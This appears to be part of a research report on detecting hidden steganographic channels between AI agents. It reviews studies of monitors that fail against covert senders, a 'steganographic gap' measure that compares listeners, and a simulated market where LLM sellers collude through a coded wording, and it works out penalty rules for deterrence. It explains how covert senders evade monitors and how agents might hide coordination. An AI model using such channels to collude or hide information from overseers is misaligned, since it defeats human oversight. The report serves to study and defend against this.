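Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* that studying the text may not be enough to find hidden information, even if the operator knows exactly how an honest agent writes. They imagine an agent that reads incident records and tells another agent which of 16 routes each incident should take. Each record also contains a private yes-or-no fact that the receiver doesn't need.

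In their example, two senders route every incident correctly, and for any given route they send the same messages with the same frequencies. The first sender's messages reveal 4 bits about the record, just enough to name one of 16 routes. The second sender's messages reveal 5 bits, and the extra bit is the private fact. An auditor who sees every message, every action and every correct route can't tell the two senders apart.

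The auditor doesn't have the private record behind each message. If it knew the private fact, it could identify the sender correctly 75% of the time from a single message, but the operator would have to show it the data that the system is supposed to protect. Even the full record wouldn't help if the sender and the insider shared a secret key, as in the example of the two employers.

Knowing how often each message appears is enough to determine how much information leaks only if, for each route, the honest sender would always write the same message or the record holds nothing else to reveal. A fixed format can meet the first condition. When Pandey and colleagues passed on only the route, the accuracy of a decoder that had always recovered the private fact fell to 49.95%, and no routing decision changed.

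#### Honest messages also depend on private facts

In the experiment, the honest sender was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. It was instructed not to disclose administrative details, but it stated at least one in 18.8% of its messages. So a monitor can't treat every connection between messages and private facts as a sign of a hidden channel.

These connections can also help a monitor. Suppose honest agents already use some phrases more often when the private fact is true. A sender that adds its own code will change how often those phrases appear. If honest messages don't depend on the fact, there may be no such pattern to disturb. For one kind of covert sender, Pandey and colleagues prove that the detectable change is proportional to how strongly honest messages already depend on the fact. By their formula, halving that dependence means a monitor needs about four times as many messages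 (calculated here). Honest agents that reveal less about the fact therefore protect privacy better but make this kind of leak harder to find.

They tested several monitors on such a sender. A decoder recovered the private fact from all 8,192 test messages, and routing accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 98.9% for the honest sender. In the table, the ranking score is the chance that a monitor rates a random covert sample as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

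| What the monitor uses | Messages per verdict | False alarms | Covert samples caught | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure of the text | 1 | 3.9% | 4.1% | 0.50 |
| Patterns of characters | 1 | 6.4% | 6.2% | 0.49 |
| How unlikely the text is for the honest model | 1 | 14.1% | 14.3% | 0.50 |
| Knowledge of the covert sender's method | 1 | 4.0% | 8.3% | 0.65 |
| Knowledge of the covert sender's method | 16 | 1.6% | 56.3% | 0.97 |
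| The private fact and the code | 16 | 2.9% | 100% | 1.00 |

The general-purpose monitors were useless here. The monitor given the method scored 0.97 over 16 messages, but only 0.54 against a second covert sender designed to leave the overall pattern of messages unchanged. That sender still revealed the private fact 97.7% of the time. Only the monitor given the private fact still detected this sender.

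### Measuring who gains

Anwar and colleagues look for hidden information by comparing how much a message helps different listeners. An observer gives the same message and task to two equally able listeners, only one of whom knows the code, and compares how much each improves. If the message contains useful hidden information, the listener who knows the code should improve more.

The comparison uses their measure of usable information, with each reader decoding as well as it can:

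usable information = best expected payoff with the message − best expected payoff without it

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers:

gap = insider's usable information − comparison listener's usable information

normalized gap = gap / insider's usable information

Suppose a message raises the insider's accuracy on some task from 50% to 80%, a gain of 30 percentage points, and the comparison listener's from 50% to 60%, a gain of 10. The gap is 20 points, and the normalized gap is 20/30, which means that two-thirds of the insider's gain is unavailable to the comparison listener.

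Comparing listeners doesn't require a sample of innocent text. It can also work when hidden messages can't be detected by reading the text alone, because the evidence comes from how well the listeners perform. The size of the performance gap between listeners depends on how useful the hidden content is, not on its length, so one important bit can produce a large gap. A watermark that only identifies which model wrote a text is also hidden information, but it produces no gap on tasks it doesn't help with.

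The observer must be able to replay the message to both listeners and see what they would do without letting them do damage. The benefit also has to appear during the test. Schroeder de Witt similarly argues that watching for the effects of hidden messages helps only if those effects become visible in time to prevent harm.

### Experiments with known codes

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on codes they had created, so they knew when it should be high. In most experiments, the same model was both sender and insider, writing out its reasoning and then using it to answer.

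In the simplest test, Qwen2.5-14B wrote reasoning for mathematics and other questions, and the researchers scrambled a growing share of the words before showing the reasoning to the comparison listener. When the comparison listener was also Qwen2.5-14B, the normalized gap rose from 0 when every word was readable to 1 when all were scrambled. With a weaker 3B model as the listener, the gap started out negative, because that model did worse on its own and so gained more from readable reasoning.

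Another test used three versions of a small model trained to track a series of coin flips. The first reasoned in plain words, the second used two code words, and the third used the same two code words plus two more.

| Insider's code | What the comparison listener had learned | Normalized gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four code words | No code words | 0.92 |
| Four code words | Two of the four | 0.29 |
| Two code words | No code words | 0.70 |
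| Four code words | All four | About 0 |

The listeners in the second and third rows each lacked two code words, but the gaps were very different. An observer therefore has to measure what a listener can work out instead of inferring it from what the listener was taught.

The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of reasoning in cipher. The listeners had to recover a secret input that would activate a backdoor in a program. The gap grew as GPT-4.1 received more training.

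Another test checked for false alarms. A model summarized loan applications and, in effect, signaled the decision through the tone of its summary. The model and an ordinary version of it could both read the tone, and each predicted the decision with 88% accuracy. The gap between them was not positive, which is correct because nothing was hidden from a capable reader.

In the last set of tests, the researchers taught a model six private codes for loan summaries. Insiders predicted every decision correctly, while listeners trained on ordinary summaries were right 48% to 74% of the time, a gap of 27 to 52 points. Paraphrasing was a much less reliable way to find these codes. A mild paraphraser left five of the six largely readable. A more aggressive one damaged the content of 16% of the summaries, so a drop in performance after paraphrasing may come from a lost code or a lost fact.

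### Which task, and which listener?

The gap for the same text can be zero on one task and large on another. In one experiment, the researchers scrambled the words in a model's reasoning but left the numbers alone. The comparison listener could still work out the answers, so the gap on that task was close to zero. It was much worse at finding remarks that showed the model knew it was being tested, so the gap there was large.

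Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, some hidden message leaves no gap on the listed tasks but does leave one on another task. They also prove that in their model, where the two listeners differ only in whether they have the key, a message with no gap on any listed task contains nothing hidden that would help the insider with those tasks. An operator should therefore test the tasks on which a hidden message would do the most harm. Adding tasks can only shrink the set of hidden messages that go undetected.

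A hidden message may be useless to the insider during the test but become useful later, when the insider learns another fact. A test that finds no hidden information is therefore reliable only if the listeners know during the test what the insider will know when it acts.

Choosing the listener is probably harder. A listener that is too weak can create a gap even when nothing is hidden. Anwar and colleagues give an example in which the message is a noisy clue to a yes-or-no question and contains no code. A listener who uses the clue properly is right 69% of the time, while one who can't use it and always gives the same answer is right 50% of the time, a gap of 19 points.

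Even a capable listener can do badly if the style is unfamiliar. For one of the loan codes, the listener was right only 47.8% of the time, a gap of 52 points. Asking it to rewrite the summary in its own style before deciding raised its accuracy to 65.2% and reduced the gap to about 35 points. Giving listeners more time to reason also reduced the gap in the coin-flip task, because they began to work out the code.

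A listener that is another copy of the insider's model should match the insider's ability, but it may understand the code without being told. In the cipher experiment, listeners based on GPT-4.1, the model that wrote the messages, showed smaller gaps than listeners based on GPT-5. Testing with a copy may therefore miss a code that related models share, while testing with a different model may produce a false alarm because that model interprets messages differently. Anwar and colleagues suggest comparing several listeners. A gap that persists with highly capable listeners is better evidence of a hidden message.

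The operator must also trust the listener. A listener that knew the code would make the gap look too large if it concealed the code, or too small if it secretly used it. There may be no listener that is as able as the strongest models, unfamiliar with their codes and known to be trustworthy.

### Two agents in one market

A steganographic gap shows that the insider could benefit from a message, but the insider may not have acted on it. In October 2026, Denamganaï used the simulated market described at the start to test whether one agent acts on another's code. Each market had three sellers and three buyers, all run by DeepSeek V4 Flash, and lasted ten hours. In some markets, one seller had a private code for working out, from the wording of another seller's remarks, whether to hold or lower its own price.

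The test replays a logged decision:

1. The insider gets its original instructions and the other seller's message, and chooses a price several times.
2. It does this again after a paraphraser has changed the wording of the message but kept the meaning.
3. An outsider takes the insider's place and goes through the same two steps. It is a fresh copy of the same model with the same role and public history, but without the insider's private instructions or notes.

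Denamganaï sorts each choice into lowering the price, holding it, raising it or withdrawing the offer. The effect of the rewording is half the sum of the absolute changes in how often the agent makes each choice, minus the difference that chance alone would produce. Suppose the insider holds its price 90% of the time after the original message and 30% after the reworded one, and lowers it otherwise. Ignoring chance, the effect is 0.6. If the outsider's choices don't change, the gap between the effects on the two agents is also 0.6.

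The test used ten markets of each kind and replayed 40 hours for each row below. The last two rows cover different hours from the same ten markets. The final column gives the verdicts of Claude Haiku 5.5, a monitor that read every seller's messages.

| Market | Gap (95% interval) | Markets the monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to collude | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
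| Shared bonus, plans stated openly | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus and code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Code, open statement agrees with it | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 of 10 |
| Code, open statement contradicts it | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 9 of 10 |

The gap was large in markets with a code and near zero in markets without one. The monitor didn't help, because it flagged markets without a code at least as often as those with one. It may have been partly right about the first row, since the sellers there discussed price floors without being told to. When the monitor read only the messages from the seller that sent the code, it found no collusion in any of the 50 markets.

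This test doesn't require the observer to choose a task, because it uses the decision the insider actually faced. It also points to the agent that acted on the message. But it covers only codes in the wording, and it can't find collusion that needs no messages, such as when sellers keep prices high because they share a bonus. The test could also miss a convention built into the model itself, because the outsider is a copy of the insider.

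The experiment was also an easy case because the messages came from a script, Denamganaï told the insider the code, and the paraphraser reliably removed it. Each gap is an average over ten markets, so it doesn't show how often the test would wrongly flag a single pair of agents. An operator would need to know that rate before punishing anyone.

### When a test deters

Finding a hidden message after the fact is useful, but the outsider's open message becomes trustworthy again only if agents stop using the hidden channel. For that to be an equilibrium, a pair that starts using the channel must expect to end up worse off. Denamganaï's experiment can't show this, because it assumes the colluders don't know about the test.

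The false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate. The penalty rule for lies also applies to hidden channels, with the gain from the channel replacing the gain from a lie. The next table applies this rule to three of the monitors above, assuming that a pair loses its gain when caught. The figures are this report's own calculations, given as multiples of what a pair would gain from the messages under test.

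| Monitor | Smallest penalty that deters | Average cost to an honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the method, judges 16 messages together | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Knows the method, judges one message | 21 | 0.85 |
| Reads all sellers' messages in the market | None works | – |

Judging 16 messages together makes covert signaling easy to deter, although the rates behind this finding come from only 64 honest and 64 covert sets. The market monitor can't deter the code. It flagged 60% of the markets with only a code and 90% of those where nobody had been told to collude, so a penalty based on its verdicts would make honesty the worse choice.

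In the earlier example, the sender with a valuable partner and a minor competitor could gain 1 per message from a hidden channel, or 16 over 16 messages. With the first monitor in the table, a penalty of 12.8 would remove that gain. An honest sender would lose an average of 0.2 of the 32 it earns to false alarms. The insider would go back to relying on the open message, which would keep that message honest for the competitor too. Unlike a penalty for false claims, this one doesn't require the operator to find out where the parts were.

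But that monitor knew the covert sender's method, which an operator usually won't. Comparing listeners doesn't require knowing the method. It also works as a deterrent, because the benefit the pair gets from colluding is the evidence against them. An insider that ignores the hidden message produces no gap between the listeners, but it also gains nothing. If it can't tell a test from ordinary work, it has to give up the benefit everywhere to avoid detection, much as a receiver that needs plausible deniability has to leave part of a secret unused.

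The more precisely the operator can measure the gap between the listeners, the more of their benefit colluders must give up. Suppose the two listeners do equally well without the message and are right about 70% of the time with it. After 1,000 independent trials each, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 percentage points, so a much larger advantage would probably show. Halving that margin takes four times as many trials (calculated here). For routine decisions, an advantage of a few points may not be worth a severe penalty. If a single decision can do great harm, even a small undetected advantage may be too much, and the agents may need to use the channel only once.

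The operator therefore has to make tests resemble real work, for example by replaying logged cases. Agents should know that tests happen but not which cases are tests. Anwar and colleagues also suggest keeping the comparison listener's identity secret or using several listeners. They think an insider would find it harder to hide its ability in such a test than in an ordinary evaluation, because it would have to match a listener it doesn't know, and ignoring the message completely would look suspicious.

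Even an imperfect test can help an outsider decide whether to believe the open message. In the earlier example, the open message became worthless once the chance of a hidden channel reached 50%. Suppose the outsider thinks the chance is 60%, and a test with the error rates of the 16-message monitor then finds nothing. If a pair with a channel would have used it during the test, the chance falls to 40%. Believing the message would then lead the outsider to the right supplier 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing (calculated here).
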